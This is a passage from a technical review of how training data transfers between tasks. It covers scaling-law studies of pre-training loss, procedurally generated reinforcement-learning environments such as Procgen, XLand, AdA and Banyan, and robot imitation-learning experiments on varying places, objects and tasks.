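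One such law resembles effective data transferred. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) gives each ordered pair of data types an exchange rate, τ, that converts samples of one into effective samples of the other. If τ were 0.1, for example, 10,000 scans of one type would count as 1,000 of the target type. The rate can depend on direction, so type A may help with B more than B helps with A. Because the rate is fixed, a given number of scans of another type adds the same number of effective samples however many target scans there are, whereas in the formula of Hernandez and colleagues the transferred data grows slowly with the target data.

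The benefit of relevant data may also change with scale. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), the exponent for data depends on both the type of pre-training data and the test. Performance can therefore improve faster with one mixture than with another as training grows, and the better mixture for a small model may not be better for a large one.

Developers can also mix scarce target data into pre-training instead of saving it for fine-tuning, but then they have to decide how often to repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) fitted a rule for this on pairs of languages and applied it to two small target sets mixed with general data. The rule gave 35 repetitions for a set of Wikipedia articles and 17 for a set of scientific papers. The results were slightly worse than the best found by direct search. The exact number of repetitions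 mattered little, especially for smaller sets.

How long a model trains on the target also affects the apparent benefit of pre-training. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) studied this in a linear model and in language models. When pre-training data grew along with target data, fine-tuned language models' loss could fall faster than that of models trained on either kind of data alone. This advantage shrank when the models trained longer on the target. A scaling exponent measured after short fine-tuning may therefore partly reflect unfinished training.

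### Whether a lower loss means better results

All these measurements depend on the chosen score. Two models with the same loss on Python may write working programs at different rates, since one wrong token can break a program but barely change the average loss. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure a multiplier based on working programs, which could be larger or smaller than one based on loss.

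Success rates can't always show how many times less data a pre-trained model needs. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a shape-matching task absent from its pre-training. The model reached 69.5% accuracy after 1,000 training steps and 77.7% after 5,000, while a model trained from scratch stayed at 0%. Pre-training clearly helped, but we can't calculate how much data it saved without a from-scratch model that reaches 70%.

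Whether a lower pre-training loss leads to better results on later tasks is a separate question, which leading AI companies have recently argued about. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pre-training loss as a shared measure of progress and published the figures for the company's models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated from 13 of these models that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

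Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2021 transfer study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed only in part. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on a combined measure of ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted that GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored 127. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that OpenAI's pre-training loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress between them came from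 later training.

These comparisons show that later training can add a great deal of ability. But because the models also differed in their later training, the comparisons don't show that pre-training loss is a poor guide to transfer. A fair test would give each pre-trained model the same fine-tuning.

Such tests suggest that loss predicts large differences between models well but small ones poorly. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviewed earlier studies and found that results on later tasks depend mostly on loss, with model size and computing power adding little once loss is known. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained language models on altered versions of scarce text. Every version beat the ordinary method's average accuracy of 41.0% on five tests without fine-tuning, but the ranking by loss did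 not exactly match the ranking by accuracy.

Fine-tuning can further weaken the link between pre-training loss and later test results. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), small language models with clearly different pre-training losses all scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on a set of language tests after full fine-tuning. Pre-training loss predicted the results better when the researchers froze the network and trained only its last layer. A likely reason is that full fine-tuning can make up for weaknesses in the original features.

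A model with lower pre-training loss can also do worse after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pre-trained three versions of a billion-parameter model that differed only in how strongly training pulled the weights towards zero. The version with the weakest pull had the lowest loss, 2.609, compared with 2.621 and 2.706. After the same kind of fine-tuning on reasoning problems, both of the others clearly outperformed it.

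In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), a study of models of electrical brain recordings, one model's pre-training loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 between the 29th and 49th passes through the data, while its accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another model's accuracy also fell as pre-training continued, even when the researchers froze its features for the later tasks. The features themselves had therefore become less useful for those tasks, and damage during fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

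*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that more pre-training data may not predictably improve results on the target when the pre-training and target data differ substantially. For models of heart recordings, *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) relates losses on new and familiar data by a power law. It uses the reducible loss, which is the part that training can still reduce. The reducible loss on new data is proportional to the reducible loss on familiar data raised to a power κ. If κ were 0.5, halving the reducible loss on familiar data would cut the reducible loss on new data by only 29%. A developer can't find κ from the pre-training curve alone and has to test on the new data.

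## Simulated worlds: agents trained on thousands of generated tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards that score the results. Training adjusts the agent's policy so that it collects more reward over time.

When a program generates the environments, researchers can set exactly how many training tasks there are and how they differ. They can also change the number of tasks while keeping the amount of training fixed, and test the agent on goals or rules they know it has never seen.

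### Domain randomisation

A simulator never matches the real world exactly, so developers often vary its appearance and physics during training, a technique called domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to pick them out of clutter.

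*GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated drone to balance a pole in two separate runs. In one run the drone's properties stayed the same, and in the other the program rescaled its mass, inertia and motor response times by up to 10% every ten attempts. The policy trained with this variation scored slightly lower during training (398 against 428), but over 1,000 test attempts with random properties it averaged 643, compared with 440 for the other policy. The test took place in the same simulator, so it shows robustness to varied physics but not transfer to a real drone.

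More variation isn't always better. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of variation for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with a narrow range, 0.27 with a wide one, and 0.20 with a tuned one. A policy that has to work under extreme conditions tends to become cautious and therefore less accurate under ordinary ones.

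The kind of variation matters too. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and table height helped real robots more than varying the background, lighting or clutter, although varying all five worked best. Randomising the simulated physics was not enough for a four-legged robot that He and Xu describe. Its developers first had to model the motors more accurately, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

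Theory also suggests that training on too wide a range of simulators can hurt transfer. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites an upper bound on how much performance an agent loses when it moves to the real world after training equally on N candidate simulators. The bound grows as N³ log N, so doubling the number of simulators raises it more than eightfold. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the bound is a reason to use some real data to narrow the range. He and Xu describe a method that does this by adjusting the simulator until its movements match recorded ones.

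### Procgen: new levels of the same game

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) used the 16 games of Procgen to measure how much variety an agent needs. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new levels. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so agents with 100 levels averaged 2 million steps per level, while those with 100,000 levels averaged 2,000.

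In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close this gap. Because the total amount of training was fixed, the improvement came from variety, not extra practice. In many games, once there were enough levels, adding more even raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of difficulties, since what an agent learns on easier levels can help it with harder ones.

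They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

Each Procgen agent was trained and tested on the same game, with the same goal and rules. The results therefore cover only new levels of a familiar game, and don't show whether training on many games would help with another one. The agents also had no chance to learn from the new levels.

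### XLand: new games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) also varied the goal. In its simulated 3D environment, XLand, a task consists of a landscape, a game and the behaviour of the other players. A program builds each goal by joining simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent, with "and", "or" and "not". The agent receives its own goal as an input.

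The agents trained on about 700,000 games over five generations, with each generation learning partly from the previous generation's best agent. Throughout training, the system chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. In a simplified version of the method, choosing tasks at random instead lowered the agent's 10th-percentile score across tasks by about 65%.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of 11,746 held-out tasks, and the rest were impossible even for humans. Earning some reward is an easy standard to meet, because one rewarded moment in a two-minute game was enough. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference score from the best mixture of trained agents, but that reference score may not be close to the best possible score.

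The agent could also play hand-made versions of Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek without having trained on either. But its failures on other hand-made tasks showed gaps in its training. When a task contained a chasm with no way out, the agent fell in; the training worlds had no such traps. It also failed at tasks that required it to build several ramps or to lead a player that was following it onto a particular floor.

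Stooke and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent on some of the hand-made tasks for 100 million steps each, about 30 minutes of training. On average it reached at least 77% of the best possible score, compared with 39% before fine-tuning and 9% for an agent trained from scratch for the same 100 million steps. Fine-tuning also taught it to lead the other player to the right floor. The benefit of pre-training was large, but because the from-scratch agent earned nothing on most of the tasks, we can't tell from these results how much experience pre-training replaced.

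The study also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the number of games, because it removed other parts of the method one by one but did not compare agents trained on many games with agents trained on few. The controls and physics stayed the same throughout.

### AdA: new rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand so that some of the rules also changed from task to task. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube replaces them. In many tasks the agent, AdA, can't see the rules and has to discover them by experiment.

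AdA gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Its weights don't change during the test, so it learns in context, from examples it gathers itself.

AdA's scores improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. Humans could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In one, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in AdA's training.

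These results are better evidence for a general learning procedure than the results from Procgen or the first XLand. An agent that had memorised the rules of its training tasks would be misled when the rules changed, whereas AdA tried combinations and repeated the ones that worked. But the rules all have the same form, in which some objects disappear and others replace them, so AdA may have learned to investigate only rules of this kind.

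Bauer and colleagues also tested which parts of the training mattered:

- **Task pool.** Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million. The difference was larger on harder tasks and for larger networks.
- **Curriculum.** Agents that trained on randomly drawn tasks did much worse than agents whose tasks were selected to match their current ability.
- **Memory.** An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses everything it has seen into one running summary, did not adapt. Networks that could look back at individual moments did, and longer memories gave better results.
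- **Number of trials.** Agents that had trained with at most six trials per task stopped improving after 13. Training with up to 24 trials and a longer memory let them keep improving for over half an hour.

The larger pool had more landscapes (50,000 instead of 4,000) and more games (500,000 instead of 50,000), so the comparison doesn't show which kind of variety helped. Even the smaller pool was huge, and the benefit of going from a hundred tasks to a thousand could be quite different. AdA's weights were fixed during the tests, so the study didn't measure how well AdA would keep learning if training continued on new tasks.

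### Kinetix and the limits of variety

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks. Each task has a random arrangement of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, but the object the agent controls might be a car, a walking machine or a rocket.

Many random levels are trivial or impossible, so the training method favours levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The value is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

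After 5 billion steps of training, the agents solved most of the small hand-made test levels and some of the medium ones zero-shot. They improved only slowly on large levels. Fine-tuning a pre-trained agent on each large level generally worked much better than training from scratch, but the pre-trained agent learned more slowly on one level that involved steering around large obstacles with thrusters.

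One level shows how pre-training can make a task learnable. A car has to reverse away from its goal to build up enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained from scratch for a billion steps never reached the goal, so it never received a reward. The pre-trained agent succeeded about 5% of the time before any practice on the level, which gave it enough rewards to learn from. A little fine-tuning then made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues saw this on only 2 of their 74 hand-made levels.

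Later studies suggest that varied training helps less when a new task needs a different skill. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained on 10,000 versions of a simulated walker and adapted to new versions. When it trained on 45 robot-arm tasks, it learned them well but failed on five held-out ones. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that more diverse training improved test results on the same family of robot-arm tasks, but entirely new tasks remained hard for every method it compared. Training on 45 different skills may not teach what a new one requires, even though 10,000 versions of one walker may thoroughly cover another version.

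### Banyan: a single shift

In all these studies, the agent either stops learning before the test or goes on to learn one new task. Seth and colleagues designed Banyan to study agents that keep learning as the tasks keep changing.

A Banyan task takes place on a six-by-six grid. The agent sees the whole grid and the object it must produce, but not the recipe, which can be up to six levels deep. If it joins two objects that combine into something the recipe doesn't need, the attempt fails. Tasks vary along three axes: the layout (where the walls and objects are), the object assignment (which objects fill each place in the recipe) and the topology (the shape of the recipe, and so the order of sub-goals).

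The agent trains on one set of tasks for 100 million steps and then on a second, held-out set. The transfer gap is its success rate at the start of the second set minus its success rate at the end of the first. If success falls from 80% to 30%, the gap is −0.5. A gap of zero means the agent starts the new tasks as well as it finished the old ones. The gap measures forward transfer, the effect of earlier training on later tasks. Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks, measured here as the change in success on the first set after the agent has trained on the second. A negative value means the agent has forgotten some of what it knew.

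Seth and colleagues varied one axis at a time, using 1 to 10,000 layouts or object assignments, or 1 to 256 topologies. More diversity in the first set brought the transfer gap towards zero on every axis, for two quite different learning algorithms. The amount of training was the same at every level of diversity, so extra practice can't explain the result.

The topology result is the most informative, because only a new topology requires a new order of steps. The gap still shrank, which suggests that the agents had learned something about combining familiar steps. Only diversity in topologies clearly improved backward transfer.

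The transfer gap is meaningful only alongside the success rate, because an agent that fails at every task in both sets has a gap of zero.

The effect was weaker in a second environment, where the agent steers a point around a square and collects objects by touching them. Increasing the number of object assignments from 1 to 1,000 shrank the gap only from about −0.95 to −0.5, so even the agents with the most varied training lost about 50 percentage points of success when the tasks changed. Backward transfer improved more, from about −0.8 to around zero, so these agents forgot almost nothing.

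### Banyan: ten sets of tasks in a row

Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in succession, for 100 million steps each. Every set contained n layouts and n topologies, none of which appeared in any other set. Greater diversity again brought the transfer gap towards zero at each change. But it did not keep improving what the agents achieved by the end:

| Layouts and topologies per set (n) | Combinations per set | Success at the end of the tenth set |
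|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 94% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 89% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 87% |
| 128 | 16,384 | 83% |
| 256 | 65,536 | 81% |

With n = 16, the agents kept getting better at learning new tasks, and their success at the end of each set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With n = 256, this figure was already 79% on the third set and only 81% on the tenth. Meanwhile, success on the first set rose from 77% to 93%, even though the agents had not trained on it since the beginning.

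The agents could still learn after the most diverse training. The agents began the first set with random weights, so their result on it can serve as a rough from-scratch baseline if all ten sets are equally hard. By this measure, training on nine earlier sets added 25 points with n = 16 and 4 points with n = 256. High diversity removed most of the later benefit of pre-training, but it didn't cause negative transfer in the usual sense, since the agents did no worse than new ones.

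The comparison between levels of diversity has a weakness because n changes the target set as well as the earlier training. With n = 256, the agents had at most about 1,500 steps for each combination of layout and deepest recipe, compared with about 390,000 with n = 16, so the tenth set may have been harder to learn in the time available. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since the n = 256 agents reached 93% on the first set, which was just as varied. Researchers could separate the two effects by varying the diversity of the first nine sets and giving every agent the same tenth set.

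### Attempts to restore learning

Seth and colleagues tried three established methods for helping networks to keep learning. None of them restored steady improvement at high diversity.

Replay returns the agent to earlier tasks so that it doesn't forget them. After each new set of tasks, the agent trained for another 20 million steps on an earlier set. Since the agents with the most diverse training were already improving on old tasks, forgetting was probably not their main problem.

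Continual backpropagation is designed to maintain a network's plasticity (its ability to learn from new data) by regularly replacing a few of the least useful units with fresh ones. Its failure here fits with *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025), which looked for inactive units in networks learning many robot-arm tasks at once. Larger networks had more inactive units when they trained on 10 tasks, but there were almost none with 50 tasks. Diverse training may therefore keep units active without ensuring that they learn what is particular to the next set of tasks.

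The third method gives each set of tasks its own output layer, or head, while the rest of the network is shared. Success fell to about 10% each time the set of tasks changed, because each new head started untrained, and then recovered to roughly the level of the other methods. The agents also lost the improvement on the first set, which suggests that a shared head is important for carrying general skills back to old tasks.

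Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer gave the same pattern. So did training on Kinetix, with sets of 1 to 65,536 random levels. Success rates were lower than in Banyan, but agents with a moderate number of levels per set kept improving from set to set, while those with the most levels reached a plateau. Only agents with the most levels improved on the first set after moving on to later ones. The plateau is therefore unlikely to come from Banyan's recipes alone, although each Kinetix setting had only three runs.

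Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, suggest keeping an archive of many policies instead of a single policy that keeps changing. They argue that a policy that once worked may no longer be a good starting point after training on other tasks. Seth and colleagues did not test such an archive or any combination of their three methods.

### General skills and specific knowledge

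Seth and colleagues suggest that, when tasks are highly diverse, further training refines what all the tasks have in common at the expense of what is specific to the new tasks. They compare this to primacy bias, where a network's early experience tends to shape what it learns later. It may also be related to ossification in small language models, where pre-training hurts performance once target data is plentiful.

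The same object can appear in several of the ten sets, but no two sets share a pair of objects that a recipe combines. Agents can therefore carry over general skills, such as moving around and bringing objects together, but they have to learn which objects to combine in each set. If the agents learned the pairs in the first set early on, better general skills would later raise their success on it, as happened. If they learned the pairs in the tenth set less well, their success there would remain lower even with the same general skills.

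This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. The study measured success rates and did not examine what the networks had stored. One test would check separately whether agents know the pairs in each set and how well they carry out a recipe they are given. If the hypothesis is right, agents late in the sequence should carry out recipes well but know the pairs poorly.

The networks were also small. Judging by its layer sizes, the standard one has about 5.6 million parameters, compared with 533 million in the larger version of AdA. Seth and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of layer sizes, up to tens of millions of parameters, and the most diverse training gave the least improvement in every case. This is evidence against a simple lack of capacity as the cause of the plateau in networks within that range. It doesn't show whether much larger networks, such as the language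 models that now act as agents in games and on the web, would also plateau.

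## Robots in new places and with new objects

A program can generate another simulated level at almost no cost, but to vary a real robot's training data, someone has to find another kitchen or buy another mug and then record the task with it. Developers with a limited budget therefore need to know whether to spend it on more places, more objects, or more demonstrations with those they have.

### Places, objects and demonstrations

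Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied this question for imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying demonstrations, in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which people can carry into ordinary rooms, and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They trained each policy on only one task. In one task, the robot pours water from a bottle into a mug and sets the bottle on a coaster. In another, it places a computer mouse on its pad, facing forwards.

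For each task, the team recorded three sets of demonstrations, covering 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 pairs of a different place and object. Each object, place or pair had about 120 demonstrations. They then trained policies on 1 to 32 of these objects, places or pairs, using all or a fraction of the demonstrations for each. This separates the effect of variety from the effect of the number of demonstrations. For example, 8 places with 120 demonstrations each and 32 places with 30 each both give 960 demonstrations.

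Every test used objects or places that were not in the training data. Testers awarded up to three points for each step of the task, and a policy's score was the share of possible points it earned. To limit bias, they ran several policies in random order from the same starting positions.

With 8 training objects, policies scored above 0.8 on unseen objects, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. New places were harder than new objects when the training data included only a few. Adding places helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. The results roughly followed a power law:

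1 − score = β · X^(−a)

X is the number of training objects, places or pairs, and β and a are fitted constants. Each doubling of X therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining gap to a perfect score. The team found no such clear law for the number of demonstrations when places and objects were fixed. Performance rose quickly and then levelled off at 50 demonstrations per pair (400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32).

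They tried this method of 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight new places with new objects, average success rates on the four tasks ranged from 85% to 92.5%. Success rates varied between places, with standard deviations of 10 to 19 percentage points.

The power law is less certain at larger scales. For the mouse task, it predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as the team had, and each fit uses only six data points. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies that receive a box marking the object to handle, and tested them on unseen objects in an unseen place. More training objects always helped, but the study concluded that the gains level off in a way the simple power law does not capture.

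The policies also depended on a visual network pre-trained on a broad set of images. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, the pouring policy scored 0.90. It scored 0.03 when they started the same network from random weights, and 0.00 when they kept the pre-trained features frozen. So 32 places were enough only when the network already had useful visual features and could adjust them. The frozen result is also a reason for caution in applying the linear theory of shared features, because the learner in that theory never adjusts its representation.

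Later studies also found that variety helps when the amount of data is fixed. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes tests in which π0.5, a generalist robot model, was trained on the same number of distinct samples from 3 to 104 locations. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and the 104-location model came close to one trained on the test homes. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) spread 1,000 demonstrations of stacking cups over 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds. Success in unseen scenes kept rising up to 1,000 worlds, when there was an average of only one demonstration per world.

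All of this concerns a known task in new surroundings. That is mostly a covariate shift, in which the camera images change but the way to pour water stays much the same. Variety also does not necessarily make a robot more precise. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth and precision as largely separate, and Lin and colleagues expect more dexterous tasks to need more than 50 demonstrations per pair.

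### Driving in four countries

Navigation is a harder test in one respect, because small errors can build up over a long route. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) trained policies for small pavement robots that drive to a given coordinate without a map. The training data came from an online game in which players steer real robots. After cleaning, the dataset contained 4,565 hours from 161 locations in 35 countries.

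The team tested the policies in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, on routes divided into 30 segments of 30 to 90 metres. They removed all training data collected within 95 km of the test sites, so the main policy was zero-shot. They compared it with a policy that also had 25 hours of data from each test site, and with separate policies that were each trained only on the 25 hours from one site.

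| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Distance before first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 hours from 153 other locations | 0.86 | 64 m |
| The same, plus 25 hours from each test site | 0.67 | 123 m |
| 25 hours from the test site only | 1.86 | 39 m |

The zero-shot policy did better on average than the policies trained for the test sites, even though the local policies' training data included the test route at three of the four sites. The local policies tended to repeat the routes they had seen and ignore the goal. In Wuhan, where the route passed the same spot several times with different goals, the local policy often took the wrong path.

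The comparison has two weaknesses. The policy for the Botswana site only drove straight ahead and never succeeded, which lowers the average for local training. The team could not find out why. They also tested only one amount of local data, so we can't work out how many hours of local data the broad training replaced.

Suomela and colleagues conclude that varied data can largely replace demonstrations from the test site, because success rates per segment were similar with and without them. But with local demonstrations, the robot travelled nearly twice as far before its first failure, which would matter for deliveries.

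To separate the effect of more locations from the effect of more data, the team trained 21 policies on different numbers of locations and hours per location. More hours from the same locations made almost no difference, and two hours per location seemed to be enough. With the total fixed at 128 hours, the failure rate was proportional to the number of locations raised to the power −0.229, so it fell by about 15% with each doubling. At that rate, halving the failure rate takes about 20 times as many locations.

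The choice of training locations matters as well as their number. Policies trained on one set of eight locations got stuck spinning in circles at the Kenyan site, and the problem disappeared when the team added more locations. The 15% figure comes from only four test sites, so it could be considerably different at others.

### Recordings of people at work

People can also record themselves doing a task, without a robot. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,362 hours of first-person video, along with hand positions, from 2,087 people in 240 scenes. For a controlled experiment, one laboratory recorded 16 people folding clothes and placing cups on saucers in 16 scenes.

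When the researchers increased the number of people recorded in one scene from 1 to 16, keeping the total at two hours, their models predicted a new person's hand movements more accurately. When they kept the same people and increased the number of scenes from 1 to 16, predictions improved in new scenes. Once they had a moderate amount of data, more recordings in the same scenes added little, but new scenes still helped.

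These results measure prediction error, not robot success, and Punamiya and colleagues acknowledge that robot trials are needed to confirm them. The caution is justified because Lin and colleagues found that a similar error measure often did not match how well their policies worked on a real robot.

EgoVerse includes trials on three kinds of robot, but these varied the amount of human data instead of separating the effects of scenes and people. Adding human recordings to robot demonstrations raised scores by up to 30%, although one robot got worse at packing groceries. Eight hours of varied recordings did little on their own. They helped only when the training data also included human recordings made under the same task definitions and in settings matched to the robot's, which gave the model examples that connected human movements to the robot's.

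### More scenes or more objects

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, November 2026) gives the clearest comparison of two kinds of variety. The study started with the model π0.5 and used reinforcement learning to let it practise picking up household objects. Before practice, the model succeeded about 30% of the time. All tests were in simulation.

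They compared three ways of learning from practice. Two of them separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of choosing better among the actions it proposes:

- **Filtered fine-tuning.** The robot attempts the training tasks, and the model learns to imitate its own successful attempts.
- **Best-of-N selection.** The model's weights stay the same, but a second network, called a critic, learns from the attempts to estimate how much reward an action will bring. At each step the model proposes 32 possible actions, and the robot carries out the one the critic rates highest.

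In one set of runs, the robot practised with a single object, a box, in up to 16 scenes. Adding scenes raised success in unseen scenes by 36.5 points with the critic method and by 31 points with filtered fine-tuning. But both methods made the model worse at handling unseen objects than it had been before practice. With more scenes, performance on those objects recovered under the critic method but not under filtered fine-tuning.

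In the other runs, the robot practised with up to eight objects in one scene each. With one or four objects, the critic method again did worse on unseen objects than the original model, and it did better only with eight.

This is probably because a new scene mostly changes what the camera sees, while a new object often needs a different grasp. Practising with a box in many kitchens doesn't teach a robot how to pick up a fork.

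Similarity between objects mattered too. Korniak and colleagues increased the training set from 64 to 144 tasks, adding bottle-shaped objects such as soap dispensers. The critic method's success rate with wine bottles, which were never in training, rose from 24% to 44%. Its success rate with forks and knives stopped improving at 64 tasks, perhaps because none of the added objects resembled them. This fits the view that broad training helps by including something close to the target, although the larger number of tasks may also have helped.

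The team also tested whether a critic pre-trained on 64 tasks would learn new ones faster than a critic trained from scratch. The pre-trained critic did much better at first, on both unseen scenes and unseen objects, but it lost its lead after one round of practice and did worse from then on. Pre-training helped at first but hindered later learning, as it did with the small language models that ossified.

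### When one kind of variety helps with another

Across these studies, training in varied places mainly helps robots work in new places, and the same pattern holds for people and objects. Imitation doesn't teach a network to ignore something that never changes in the training data. If the camera is always in the same position, a policy can rely on that position and still make no errors in training.

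In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025) added still images of scenes from many viewpoints, with varied lighting and clutter, to the robot's training data. They trained the visual network to compute similar features for images of the same situation and different features for images of different situations. Average success under new visual conditions rose by about 40% compared with ordinary imitation. The still images contained no robot actions, so the robot needed visual variety more than extra practice. Viewpoint was the hardest condition. Increasing the number of scenes from 100 to 10,000 raised the success rate at new viewpoints only from 27% to 43%. The study did not test entirely new objects.

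The same pattern appears in *DLO-Anything* (2026), which predicts how cables and ropes move when a robot handles them. In its fitted formula, the number of kinds of motion in the training data determines a minimum error on unseen motions that extra training scenes can't reduce. Like the EgoVerse experiments on scenes and people, this result concerns prediction error, not robot success.

But the effects of varying scenes and varying objects are not fully separate. In Korniak and colleagues' comparison with eight tasks each, varying the scenes gave an advantage of only 6.6 points on unseen scenes, and varying the objects gave 9.4 points on unseen objects. With the third method, which trains the model itself towards actions the critic rates highly, adding objects raised success above the original model's on both unseen objects and unseen scenes, while adding scenes hardly raised it on unseen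 objects. This may be because each object had its own scene, so adding objects also added scenes if those scenes differed.

Lin and colleagues found a similar overlap. Recording several objects in each place improved results in new places when they had only a few places to train on, but made almost no difference when they had 16. The tests also used new objects, so some of the gain with few places may have come from handling objects better. In EgoVerse, adding people also helped less as the number of scenes grew.

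*MolmoB0T* (2026) trained robots on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations with randomly varied rooms, objects, lighting, physics and camera positions. Its main model, trained without any real robot data, succeeded in 79.2% of real pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2% for a version of π0.5 trained on over 10,000 hours of real data. This is strong evidence that simulated variety can prepare a robot for real places. The model's design may also explain part of the lead, because another model with an older design, trained on the same simulated demonstrations, reached only 46.5%.

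### Rare situations and independent collectors

Data from thirty-two places may cover most ordinary tables, but it is unlikely to include someone opening a bottle with a spoon. Felix and Yanase (2026) argue in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* that a few teams will never record enough of these rare situations, however many hours they collect, and that robots need data from many independent contributors.

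Their argument starts from the probability q that a contributor's setting includes a given situation. If K contributors work in independently chosen settings, the probability that none of them covers it is

(1 − q)^K

If a situation occurs in one setting out of ten, data from 20 contributors has a 12% chance of missing it. If it occurs in one out of a thousand, that chance is 98%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 2,300 contributors. Averaging the chance of a miss over all situations, weighted by how often robots meet them, gives the expected share of encounters that the training data doesn't cover.

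The mathematics is sound, but it measures coverage rather than success. A robot may fail in a situation it has seen, and Lin and colleagues' policies succeeded about 90% of the time in places they had not seen. Assuming independence is also optimistic because, as Felix and Yanase acknowledge, volunteers may cluster in certain regions and kinds of home.

They report no experiments of their own. Their main evidence from robots is the power law that Lin and colleagues found for places and objects, and their company is building the data-collection platform they recommend. They propose a suitable test that keeps the number of samples fixed and varies the number of contributors, places and objects. To test their specific claim, the experiment would also have to vary contributors while keeping the places and objects the same, because the formula depends on the number of independent settings, which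 a small team that travels widely could also supply.

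## Robots given new tasks and new bodies

A robot can move in much the same way in a new place, but it has to move differently for a new task or with a new arm. A developer therefore can't use the rough power laws for places and objects to work out how many tasks a robot must practise before it can learn another one quickly.

### A blind comparison of robot policies

The most carefully controlled trial of this question is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the source of the breakfast-table example. About a third of its 1,700 hours of pre-training data came from the team's own tasks. For each test task, the team trained a baseline policy on that task's demonstrations alone and compared it with the pre-trained model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. For tasks from the pre-training set, the team also tested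 the pre-trained model without fine-tuning.

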